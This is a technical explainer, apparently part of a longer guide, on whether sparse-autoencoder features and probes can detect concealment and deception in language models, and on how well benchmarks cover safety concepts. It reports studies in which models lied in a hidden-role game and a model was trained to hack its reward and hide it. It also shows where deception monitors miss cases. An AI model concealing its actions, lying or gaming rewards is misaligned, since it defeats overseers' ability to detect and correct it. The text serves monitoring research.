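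If every further test fails, the accurate entry in the developer's table is "not found", along with the layers, probes and number of texts used. The developer can also state how strong a signal the procedure would have detected. For example, with 500 positive and 500 negative test texts, it would have had a good chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.56 but would probably have missed one of 0.52.

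## Finding out whether a feature dictionary contains the concept

A probe may show that a model represents concealment even if no feature in the developer's SAE tracks it. An SAE's dictionary can have millions of features, too many to read one by one, so the developer has to search for candidates and test the best ones. The search may miss a relevant feature because its label is unhelpful, and even a feature with the right label may stay inactive when the model deceives someone.

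### Looking up concepts by name

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues checked how completely their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered families of concepts, such as cities. The check had three steps:

1. They gave the model a phrase that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active features and asked Sonnet to describe what each one responds to.
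3. A person judged whether any of the descriptions specifically gave the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to.

This check found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could name dozens of streets in many of them. The true gap might be smaller, because a borough's feature could have ranked sixth or received a vague description. It might also be larger, because the features that passed were active on the borough's name, but nobody tested whether they were active on text that describes the borough without naming it.

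### How rare a concept can be

Templeton and colleagues then took 100–200 single-word names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common names nearly always had a feature, and rare ones seldom did. A name had an even chance of having a feature at a frequency slightly below

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

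where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live features, meaning those that were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. This held for all three dictionaries, and the last column below follows from it.

| Entries in the dictionary | Never active | Live features | Even chance at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 970 occurrences per billion tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 per billion |
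| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 83 per billion |

Suppose the name of a restricted chemical occurs 20 times per billion tokens. The largest dictionary has an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that occurs 83 times per billion, so it probably has none for this name. The developer would need about 50 million live features for an even chance. For a concept that occurs once per billion tokens, the developer would need about a billion live features, 83 times as many as the largest dictionary has. If 65% of the entries were again never active, the dictionary would need almost three billion entries. Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of training data needed to grow in proportion to the number of features.

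The rule comes from one series of SAEs, and other designs may do worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 invented concepts, so it was known what an SAE should find. The concepts' frequencies ranged from about one in 16 examples to one in 316,000. By the rule, an SAE with 3,200 features should have an even chance of finding a concept that occurs once in 3,200 examples, and about 54% of the concepts were at least that common. The best design found 43% of the concepts, and the other three found 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and the concepts they missed were mostly the rare ones.

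### Why deception may not follow the rule

A word search cannot count instances of deception. Templeton and colleagues had some false matches even with named concepts, because a search for the element lead also finds the verb. The errors would be much larger for deception, because many texts that contain "deceive" are honest texts about deception, and a status report that leaves out a deletion contains no word typical of deception. Such a report also has no single token where we would expect a feature to be active, since the concealment depends on how the report differs from the log.

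A good estimate of the frequency might not help much either. Deception is common in novels and court reports, so an SAE may have many features related to it. But these could be separate features for adultery, phishing and card tricks, with none for deception in general. The narrower concept of an assistant hiding its own action from a user is probably far rarer in ordinary text, and the rule suggests that a dictionary is unlikely to have a feature for it.

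The three-step lookup is unsuitable too. A prompt such as "The assistant concealed the deletion" names the concept, so the most active features may respond to the word "concealed" or to the topic of deleted files. The developer needs texts that show the concept without naming it. Templeton and colleagues did something similar when they searched for safety-related features. They asked Claude to write varied prompts about a topic, kept the features active on all of them, and often removed any that were also active on contrasting prompts.

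### Counting features with contrast pairs

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used contrast pairs to count the safety features in an SAE before anyone had labelled them. They made 10,000 pairs by taking queries about pornography, politics, violence and terror and having a language model rewrite each one without the concept, changing as little else as possible. In one pair, a news report about a stabbing became a report about a physical altercation.

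For $n$ pairs, let $Q_{C,i}$ be 1 if a feature is active on the original text of pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Q_{D,i}$ be the same for the rewritten text. The delta frequency of feature $k$ is the share of pairs in which it is active only on the original:

$$\text{freq}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{C,i}\,(1 - Q_{D,i})$$

If a feature is active on 60 of 100 originals, and on the rewritten versions of 20 of those 60, its delta frequency is 0.4. Weng and colleagues summarise a whole dictionary of $M$ features in two ways:

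$$L_{0,t} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\text{freq}_k > t] \qquad\qquad I_{CDF} = \int_0^1 \big(1 - F(x)\big)\,dx$$

$L_{0,t}$ counts the features with a delta frequency above a threshold $t$. $F(x)$ is the share of features with a delta frequency of at most $x$, so $I_{CDF}$ equals the average delta frequency.

They chose $t = 0.25$ because it separated the SAEs they were comparing, but there is also a theoretical reason for it. A feature that is unrelated to the concept, and is active on each text independently with probability $p$, has an expected delta frequency of $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. Such features still raise $I_{CDF}$. Subtracting the share of pairs in which a feature is active only on the rewritten text would remove this effect.

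To choose features worth labelling, Weng and colleagues required a precision above 0.75 and a recall above 0.2:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i Q_{C,i}}{\sum_i Q_{C,i} + \sum_i Q_{D,i}} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i Q_{C,i}}{n}$$

The SAEs being compared differ in $k$, the number of features that may be active on one token. Those in the table all have 20,480 features and were trained on the MLP in layer 17 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The MLP is the part of the layer that processes each token separately.

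| Features allowed per token ($k$) | Reconstruction error | $L_{0,0.25}$ | $I_{CDF}$ | Safety features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 0.0422 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 0.1172 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 0.0428 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 0.0093 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0.0097 | 0 |

As $k$ increases, reconstruction improves at every step, while the number of safety features rises and then falls to zero. A developer who chose the SAE with the lowest error would get one with no safety features. With $k = 2{,}000$, almost as many features can be active as there are numbers in the activation (2,048), so the SAE can reconstruct it well without any feature being selective. Weng and colleagues suggest that safety texts occupy a small part of the activation space, and that as the features spread to cover common subjects, fewer are left for safety. Each row describes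 a single SAE, so the exact best value of $k$ may not carry over to other models or layers.

The 1,160 safety features represent fewer than 1,160 concepts, because several of the labels that Weng and colleagues show are nearly identical, such as repeated entries for adult websites. The recall threshold also admits features that do not activate on almost 80% of the relevant texts. The precision threshold of 0.75 is easier to meet because half of the test texts contain the concept. If only one text in 10,000 contained it, a feature that just meets this threshold on the test texts would be right in only about three of every 10,000 activations.

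The full database labels 1,758 features from five layers, but its four domains do not include deception, so a developer cannot infer anything about concealment from its size. Weng and colleagues mention a possible extension to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. A developer could use the method with contrast pairs like those for concealed actions, in which the log differs and the reply stays the same. The developer should count only features active on the reply, since features for deleted files will activate on the log whether or not the assistant hides anything.

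### Making room for rare concepts

If the concept is missing, the most direct remedy is a larger dictionary, but the compute required rises quickly and many of the added features may never become active. Going from 4 million to 34 million entries multiplied the number of features that ever became active by only a little over four.

A developer can use less compute by changing the SAE's training data instead. For example, a concept might occur once in a billion tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of a collection the developer assembles. If the frequency rule applied to the new collection, about 100,000 live features would be enough. It is uncertain whether the rule does apply, because Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to the model's own training text. They therefore could not tell whether the concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in the model's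 data matters. In 2024 experiments by Muhamed and colleagues, further training on a chosen subject improved coverage of its rare concepts, which suggests that the SAE's data matters at least to some extent.

Later results are mixed. Weng and colleagues trained their SAEs on text from the four safety domains and found over a thousand safety features in a fairly small dictionary, but they did not train a general SAE of the same size for comparison. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that training SAEs on chat data made them better at detecting harmful intent in prompts, though linear probes still outperformed them.

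Training an SAE on selected data can also narrow what it learns. If all the examples of concealment come from file-management tasks, the SAE may learn features for particular kinds of file.

### Testing a label

Templeton and colleagues' work on a feature that responds to errors in code is a good example of how to test a feature's label. They first noticed the feature on a misspelled variable name in Python. It could have been a feature for Python or for spelling mistakes, so they tested it on similar errors in two other programming languages, where it was active, and on spelling mistakes in English prose, where it wasn't. It also responded to other faults, such as division by zero. When they raised its activity on correct code, the model predicted an error message. They concluded that the feature represents a broad range of code errors, but not necessarily all of them.

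Specificity is the share of a feature's activations in which the concept is present. To estimate it for four features with simple labels, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each. The strongest activations almost always matched the label, and weaker ones matched less often. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature is active when the concept is present, because this requires an unbiased collection of texts with the concept. This second measure is at least as important for safety, since a deception feature with perfect specificity can still miss most cases of deception.

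To test automatic labels, Weng and colleagues gave a language model each label and asked it to predict where the feature would be active in new texts. For labels written by DeepSeek-R1, the best of the three models they tried, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activity, which accounts for about 11% of the variation. The typical label therefore leaves out much of what determines a feature's activity.

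### Deception features that stay silent

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested features labelled as deception on models that were lying. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden teams. The model reads a transcript in which it is the secret leader of one team and is about to win an election. The other players ask which team it belongs to, so an honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had only two trials.

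The researchers then looked at features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Four features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The dictionary had about 16,000 features, so by the frequency rule it should mainly contain features for concepts that occur at least once in 16,000 tokens.

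They also took over 100 features related to deception from an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and turned them up or down while the model played, but the model kept lying. The same procedure, applied to a feature for bananas, did stop the model from mentioning them. An appendix lists a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent, and raising a feature for "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise did not.

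These results are good evidence that a developer can't rely on a label alone. They are weaker evidence that the dictionaries have no working deception feature, because the researchers selected features by label and could have missed a working one with an unhelpful label. At least one version of the prompt also included the instruction "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN", and a model may represent a bluff in a game differently from an attempt to mislead a user. Without a probe on the same transcripts, researchers can't tell whether the dictionary missed the concept or the model didn't represent it. If many directions encode deception, as Boxo and colleagues found, suppressing one feature at a time would leave the rest intact, which could also explain the steering result.

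DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the features' labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading and compared all the features in responses that made a trade with those in responses that refused. The two groups formed separate clusters. But the features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", as one would expect when only some responses contain a trade. The clusters may therefore have little to do with deception.

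In 2026, an independent researcher made a closer comparison using a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. The data contained 3,573 prompts, each with one response that concealed this objective and one that confessed it. Of 65,536 features, 43 were reportedly significantly more active on the concealing responses, using a Bonferroni-corrected p-value threshold of $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$.

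With so many responses, even a tiny difference can pass that threshold. If a feature's activity is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, an AUROC of about 0.53 is enough. The smallest published p-value corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.58, which is still close to guessing. One feature listed as significant has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which does not pass the threshold. Two of the listed features seem to respond to phrasing, one to "As an AI language model" and the other to praise for the user's question. The original Llama also showed some of the differences on the same texts, and one was larger than in the model trained to conceal. The 43 features are useful candidates for further testing, but nobody has shown that any of them is a working feature for concealment.

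### Features with holes

Even a feature that activates on many kinds of deception may not activate on a common one. Suppose a model represents deception and phishing by orthogonal unit vectors $d_A$ and $d_B$. Phishing is always deceptive, so the model's activation is $d_A + d_B$ on phishing and $d_A$ on other deception. An SAE could learn one feature for each direction. Both features would then be active on phishing, and the sparsity penalty in the training loss given earlier would be $2\lambda$.

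The SAE can reduce the penalty by learning the features $d_A$ and $d_A + d_B$ instead, with activities

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((d_A - d_B)\cdot x\big) \qquad\qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_B \cdot x)$$

On phishing, $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 1$, while on other deception, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$. The reconstruction for phishing is still perfect, but the penalty is only $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, because one feature of length $\sqrt{2}$ replaces two. Training therefore favours a "deception" feature that does not activate on phishing.

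Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in 2024. In one of their examples, a feature for words that begin with S was inactive on the word "short", because a feature for that word had absorbed the information about its first letter. A label based on the texts where a feature is most active cannot reveal such a gap, since all of those texts fit the label. The developer can find these gaps by testing the five deception concepts separately. If the general feature fails on false reports, for example, the developer can look for a narrower feature that is active there and use both.

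A feature may also stop being active when somebody rewrites the text. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They define the sensitivity of feature $i$ as

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x') = 1\big]$$

where $A_i(x)$ is 1 if the feature is active on text $x$, and $\text{Para}(x)$ is a collection of paraphrases of $x$. A sensitivity of 0.6 means that the feature remains active in 60% of the paraphrases of texts that activate it.

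Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different numbers of features were trained on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Each SAE keeps only the $k$ features with the highest scores on each token.

| Features allowed per token ($k$) | Sensitivity of rare features | Examples with a very narrow gap at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

The size of the dictionary made little difference. With larger $k$, the scores on either side of the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a feature out of the top $k$. Features nearest the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. But in the largest dictionary, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as $k$ grew. This result and Weng and colleagues' table suggest that reconstruction error is a poor way to choose an SAE for rare concepts. Huang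 and colleagues partly remedied the problem by adding a term to the training loss that keeps a feature ranked above its closest competitors in the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points.

"Rare" here means active on 0.5–5% of tokens. Huang and colleagues left out rarer features because there were too few examples. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens is about 60,000 times rarer than the bottom of that range. Low sensitivity is not always a fault, since a feature for the word "lie" should become inactive when a paraphrase says "untrue" instead. But if the feature is labelled "deception", the same result shows that the label is wrong.

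Sensitivity is measured only for texts on which the feature was already active, so it has to be reported with recall. If a feature is active on 80% of deceptive texts and has a sensitivity of 0.5, a developer can rely on it to activate on only about 40% of paraphrases of deceptive texts.

Translation can have a similar effect. Weng and colleagues traced only one request, about trafficking a child, through their features in English and Hindi. The model refused in English but gave a harmful answer in Hindi, where the activity of one feature for sexual exploitation and trafficking fell from 0.62 to zero. They attribute this to the model's weaker grasp of the concept in Hindi. If they are right, the feature accurately showed a gap in the model, which a developer could check by training a probe on Hindi texts.

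### Comparing with random features

The best feature in a large dictionary will look promising even if every feature is useless. With 50 positive and 50 negative texts, the best of about 74,000 useless, independent features would have an AUROC of around 0.75. With 500 texts of each kind, the best would still score about 0.58. As with layers, the developer should select a feature on one set of texts and report its score on another.

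Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality can distinguish learned features from random ones. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, along with three versions in which part of the SAE was random:

- *Frozen decoder*: each feature has a random direction that never changes, and the SAE learns only when to activate it.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can change during training, but its cosine similarity to the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.
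- *Frozen encoder*: what each feature responds to is random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the directions used for reconstruction.

The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary SAEs on all four measures:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting activity from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with the single best feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
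| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This version is less random than it sounds, because the SAE can still learn a good deal about the concept's direction within the limit. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, the SAE can learn $0.8r + 0.6u$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in Gemma's activation space.

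The stricter versions did worse on some measures. The frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance and the frozen encoder 60%, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had labels that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy. But the single best feature in each detected a concept almost as well as the best one in the ordinary SAE. At one setting, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues reason that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

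They present this as a criticism of the measures and do not conclude that SAEs are useless. It also gives the developer a simple control for a coverage check. If the best feature for concealment scores 0.70 on new texts and the best feature from an SAE with a frozen encoder scores 0.65, the dictionary has contributed very little. A score of 0.95 against 0.65 would be much stronger evidence of a learned feature.

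### Comparing with a probe

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models. The concepts, 500 for each task, came from the labels of Gemma Scope features, and GPT-4o mini wrote responses containing each one. Some negative examples in the test used a related word in a different sense, which makes it harder to succeed by recognising vocabulary.

Methods that learn a direction from labelled examples, including the difference of means, did best at detecting concepts, and prompting did best at steering. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though every concept came from an SAE label. A wrong label would lower an SAE's score even if the feature tracked something else perfectly, so the test measures the feature and its label together. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues also included a version that ignored the SAE labels and chose the best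 feature using the same training examples as the other methods.

Google DeepMind got similar results when detecting harmful intent, a task closer to safety monitoring. Probes did better than classifiers built from SAE features, especially on data that differed from the training data. Given both studies, a probe is the sensible first choice for a concept that somebody has already defined.

A probe can also help to locate the gap in a dictionary. The activation $x$ is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and its error, so the score of a linear probe splits into three parts:

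$$w\cdot x + b = \underbrace{(w \cdot b_{dec} + b)}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{\sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot W_{dec,i})}_{\text{features}} + \underbrace{w\cdot(x - \hat{x})}_{\text{error}}$$

The developer can calculate the AUROC of the second and third parts separately on new texts. Suppose the probe scores 0.95 on concealment. If the features alone also score 0.95, the dictionary contains the information, and the sizes of $z_i\,(w\cdot W_{dec,i})$ show whether one feature or many carry it. If the features score 0.55 and the error scores 0.93, the SAE has left out most of the concept. The developer should train a second probe on the reconstructions before drawing that conclusion, because the first probe's direction may not be the best one for reading the concept from them.

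| Result on new texts | Entry in the dictionary column |
|---|---|
| One feature separates them well, including each kind of example and paraphrases | Working feature |
| Several features together separate them, but no single one does | Present only in combination |
| A probe works on the activations but not on the reconstructions | Missing from the dictionary |
| No probe works on the activations | Not found in the model, so the dictionary cannot be judged |

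A concept that the dictionary represents only through a combination of features does not count towards dictionary coverage as defined earlier, because nobody would find it by searching for a single feature. A monitor could still use the concept through a classifier trained on the relevant features.

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as a way to find unnamed concepts. This is a reason to keep an SAE even after a probe has outperformed it, but it does not help a developer who needs to monitor a known concept such as concealment. The cost of labelled examples is a weaker argument for SAEs than it used to be. Wu and colleagues trained their methods on 144 examples per concept, each generated for less than \$0.00006, so the data for one concept cost less than a cent. Examples of deception are far more expensive because people have to check them against a record, but a developer also needs those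 examples to test whether an SAE feature works.

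## Measuring which concepts the tests exercise

A developer with a reliable probe or a working feature for concealment can run it over the test set to see whether any items involve concealment. Running a whole dictionary of features over the test set measures this for every concept in the dictionary. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers measure how much of a program their tests execute.

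### From lines of code to neurons

Statement coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing. Suppose ten of a program's 200 lines handle a full disk. If no test fills the disk, coverage is at most 95%, and a bug in those ten lines goes unnoticed. Even 100% coverage doesn't prove the program is correct, because a line can work for one input and fail for another.

Statement coverage is almost useless for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code on every input and differs only in the numbers it computes. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues counted neurons instead. If $a_n(x)$ is the activity of neuron $n$ on input $x$, the neuron coverage of a test set $T$ is

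$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons with } \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

where $t$ is a threshold that the tester chooses. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this as the neural network's version of statement coverage. On three small networks that recognise handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

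Later measures are finer-grained. DeepGauge records the range of each neuron's activity on the training data, divides it into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. It also counts values outside the range, which *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls corner cases. However, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage has only a limited correlation with robustness, so higher coverage does not necessarily mean a more reliable network.

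### Why neurons are the wrong unit for language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several of these measures on language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA. Adding inputs that the model gets wrong to a test set raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding inputs with random noise, so nearly all of the rise came from the inputs being new. The measures tracked variety better, rising as expected with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the number of categories in 30.

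Neuron coverage also reaches its maximum too soon. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated it in *RACC* for three chat models with about 7 billion parameters. A plain set of harmful requests already activated about 99% or more of the neurons, so a better test set could score only barely higher.

Superposition helps explain both results, because a recipe can activate the same neuron as a request for a weapon. A tester who sees that neuron activate can't tell which of the two the test set contains. The finer measures also require extra computation, because a tester must first record every neuron's range over the training data.

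### Counting features instead

Bohacek and colleagues replace neurons with the features of an SAE. Their method, Competency Gaps, has three formulas. The first averages a feature's activity over the tokens of an item. If item $i$ has $|x_i|$ tokens and feature $c$ has activity $z_c(x_{i,j})$ on token $j$, then

$$s_{c,i} = \frac{1}{|x_i|}\sum_j z_c(x_{i,j})$$

The second gives the coverage of the feature in a benchmark, by dividing its total by the average total of all $K$ features:

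$$\text{coverage}_c = \frac{\sum_i s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_i s_{c',i}}$$

A value of 1 means that the benchmark exercises the feature as much as it exercises the average one. The third gives the model's performance on the feature. It is a weighted average of the item scores $m_i$, which run from 0 to 1, and items count for more if the feature is more active on them:

$$\text{performance}_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

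In an invented example, a benchmark has three items and a dictionary has two features, one for managing files and one for concealment. The first item has four tokens. The file feature's activities on them are 3, 0, 5 and 0, so its average for that item is 2.

| Item | File feature | Concealment feature | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I rename several files at once? | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is this report complete? (It leaves out a deletion in the log.) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
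| Why does the spy in this novel lie to his wife? | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.0 | |

The average total is 2, so coverage is $3/2 = 1.5$ for files and $1/2 = 0.5$ for concealment. Performance is $(2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0)/3 = 0.67$ on files and $(0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1)/1 = 0.5$ on concealment.

Half of the benchmark's coverage of concealment comes from the spy novel item, where concealment is only the subject matter. The second item is closer to the concept, but it tests whether the model notices somebody else's omission. The benchmark therefore has no items that test whether the model conceals its own actions.

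Coverage is also purely relative. If the developer copied each item a hundred times, every coverage and performance figure would stay the same, so readers can't tell from these figures how many items were used.

Averaging over tokens stops long items from dominating, but it dilutes brief signals. A feature with an activity of 5 on one token of a 1,000-token transcript and 0 on the rest gets a score of 0.005. Averaging can therefore miss concealment, which may show up only at the end of a long agent transcript. As with probes, a developer can instead use the highest activity in each item, with a threshold set on texts of similar length.

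### What ten benchmarks exercise

Bohacek and colleagues combine several benchmarks by averaging a feature's coverage over all of them, counting zero for any benchmark where the feature is inactive. They call a feature missing if the result is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7% of average coverage.

They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, using a dictionary of about 45,000 labelled features and the ten benchmarks described earlier. Coverage was low for most features and very high for a few. One of the ten best-covered features concerned English Premier League football, and another marked the start of a new conversation.

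The suite as a whole lacked only the 314 features mentioned earlier, but every individual benchmark except Vectara, which tests whether summaries are faithful to a document, lacked at least 30% of the dictionary. Much of this is harmless, since a mathematics test doesn't need to cover football. When Bohacek and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which features were relevant to each benchmark, the share judged relevant ranged from 4.9% for WinoGrande, a test of pronouns, to 34.5% for Vectara. Some gaps did fall within a benchmark's own subject. For example, AGI Eval, a collection of exam questions, lacked a feature for "thorough and objective assessment of evidence".

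The gap most relevant to a release check is in the assistant's own role. The features with low coverage include those for refusing politely, keeping professional boundaries in role-play and discussing the user's messages. The features missing altogether include one for the assistant explaining its limitations.

The method may exaggerate this gap. For the ten benchmarks, it uses only the input of each item, but a feature for refusing a request may be most active when the assistant writes its reply. The researchers also analysed conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers, including the replies. A feature for rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least covered, so the use of inputs alone is unlikely to fully explain the gap. Developers should nonetheless record activations on both inputs and replies.

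Anyone can check two of the gaps by reading the benchmark items, which makes them better evidence than the labels alone. SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, had low coverage of some features in Qwen3-4B, another small model, including those for compilation and computer security. None of the 12 software projects in SWE-Bench is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, the features for Cuba and for military conflict almost never occurred together, and a keyword search found no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis.

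### How stable the figures are

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the items. The standard deviation was 0.025 for coverage and 0.014 for performance. Both are small next to an average coverage of 1, but they summarise the whole dictionary. A feature that depends on a single item would still disappear in about a fifth of the reruns, and rare safety concepts are the most likely to depend on a few items.

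Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis with an SAE for a different model, Gemma 2 2B. The two distributions had similar shapes, and many of the themes matched. For example, features related to factual accuracy were poorly covered in both dictionaries. The published examples of features missing from the whole suite look less alike. Llama's include regulatory compliance and the assistant explaining its limitations, and Gemma's include repeated characters, programming syntax and academic citations. They claim agreement only between themes, not between individual concepts, so a developer with a list of specific concepts has good reason to use an SAE trained on the model under test.

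### Limits of the performance figures

The researchers name two limits besides the one mentioned earlier, that the method cannot detect a concept without a feature. One is that a model may represent a concept clearly in an item and still answer it wrongly. A high coverage figure therefore does not show how well the model did, and the method uses only the benchmark's own scores to measure competence.

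Hard items also distort the performance figures. Suppose a feature for dates is active mainly in long puzzles that the model fails because of the arithmetic. The model will appear to handle dates poorly even if it handles them well. The method has no correction for this yet. A developer can roughly check whether the concept is causing the failures by comparing items of similar difficulty with and without the feature, or by changing only the concept in an item and running it again.

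Bohacek and colleagues tried the second approach once. Qwen3-4B had scored poorly on a feature for foreign languages and names, so they ran one logic problem ten times with unnamed characters and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. With so few runs, a two-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. The comparison also doesn't show that foreign names caused the drop, since names of any kind might have had the same effect. A third version with common English names would help distinguish these explanations.

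Some of the longest lists of weaknesses could also result from features with very few test items. Competency Gaps compares its method with garak, a tool that tests models with prompts for known vulnerabilities. On Llama, both methods found the same three weak categories, and Competency Gaps flagged over 8,000 further features outside garak's categories. But a feature that is active on only one item has a performance of zero if the model gets that item wrong. Some later tables include only features with at least 50 items spread over at least five benchmarks. A developer should apply a similar minimum before treating any feature as a weakness.

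### Coverage measured on harmful prompts

Wei and colleagues designed RACC, short for Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, for a narrower purpose. It measures how varied a set of harmful prompts is, and it needs no SAE. The calculation has three stages:

1. Collect a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, balanced across categories, and record the model's activations in its middle layers. Let $\mu_0$ be their average.
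2. Apply principal component analysis to the activations. This finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Keep the first 64 directions $v_1, \dots, v_{64}$.
3. For each prompt $x$ in the test set, with activation $h(x)$, calculate how strongly each component is present:

$$f_j(x) = v_j \cdot (h(x) - \mu_0)$$

Wei and colleagues call $f_j(x)$ a concept activation. They calculate six criteria from it, three for single components and three for combinations. The last column gives their default settings.

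| Criterion | What it measures | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Share of components that exceed a threshold on at least one prompt | 5.0 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Share of components that are among the $k$ strongest on at least one prompt | $k = 2$ |
| Feature intensity coverage | Share of intensity levels reached, averaged over components | 10 levels |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Share of clusters of calibration prompts that the test prompts fall into | 32 clusters |
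| Pairwise concept coverage | Share of pairs of components that exceed a threshold on the same prompt | 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Share of clusters with a test prompt far from the centre | Distance of 8.0 |

The criteria follow three design principles. Adding paraphrases of prompts already in the set should not raise coverage, and neither should adding harmless prompts. Adding successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse, should raise coverage more than adding other harmful prompts does.

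Wei and colleagues tested the principles using two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench. They took a plain set of harmful prompts and added equal numbers of different kinds of prompt. The figures below are average changes in coverage across three models, for the six RACC criteria and five neuron-based measures.

| Prompts added | SorryBench: RACC | SorryBench: neurons | ORBench: RACC | ORBench: neurons |
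|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Neuron coverage and RACC differed most clearly on harmless prompts. Adding these prompts raised neuron coverage far more than adding new harmful ones did, so a developer who relied on neuron coverage could improve a safety test's score by adding cooking questions. Harmless prompts hardly changed RACC. RACC was less successful with paraphrases, which on ORBench raised it about 60% as much as new prompts did.

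The evidence for the third principle is weaker than the table suggests. In a further experiment with one of the models, Wei and colleagues varied the settings and write that the single-component criteria still rose more for jailbreaks than for other harmful prompts. Their results show the opposite in most cases. At the default settings, jailbreaks produced a smaller gain than other harmful prompts on five of the six criteria, on both benchmarks.

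It is debatable whether a coverage measure should rise when an attack succeeds. In software testing, a line counts as covered whether or not the test finds a bug there. If successful attacks raise coverage, a test set will score lower on a model that resists attacks than on one that doesn't, even if it exercises the same concepts in both.

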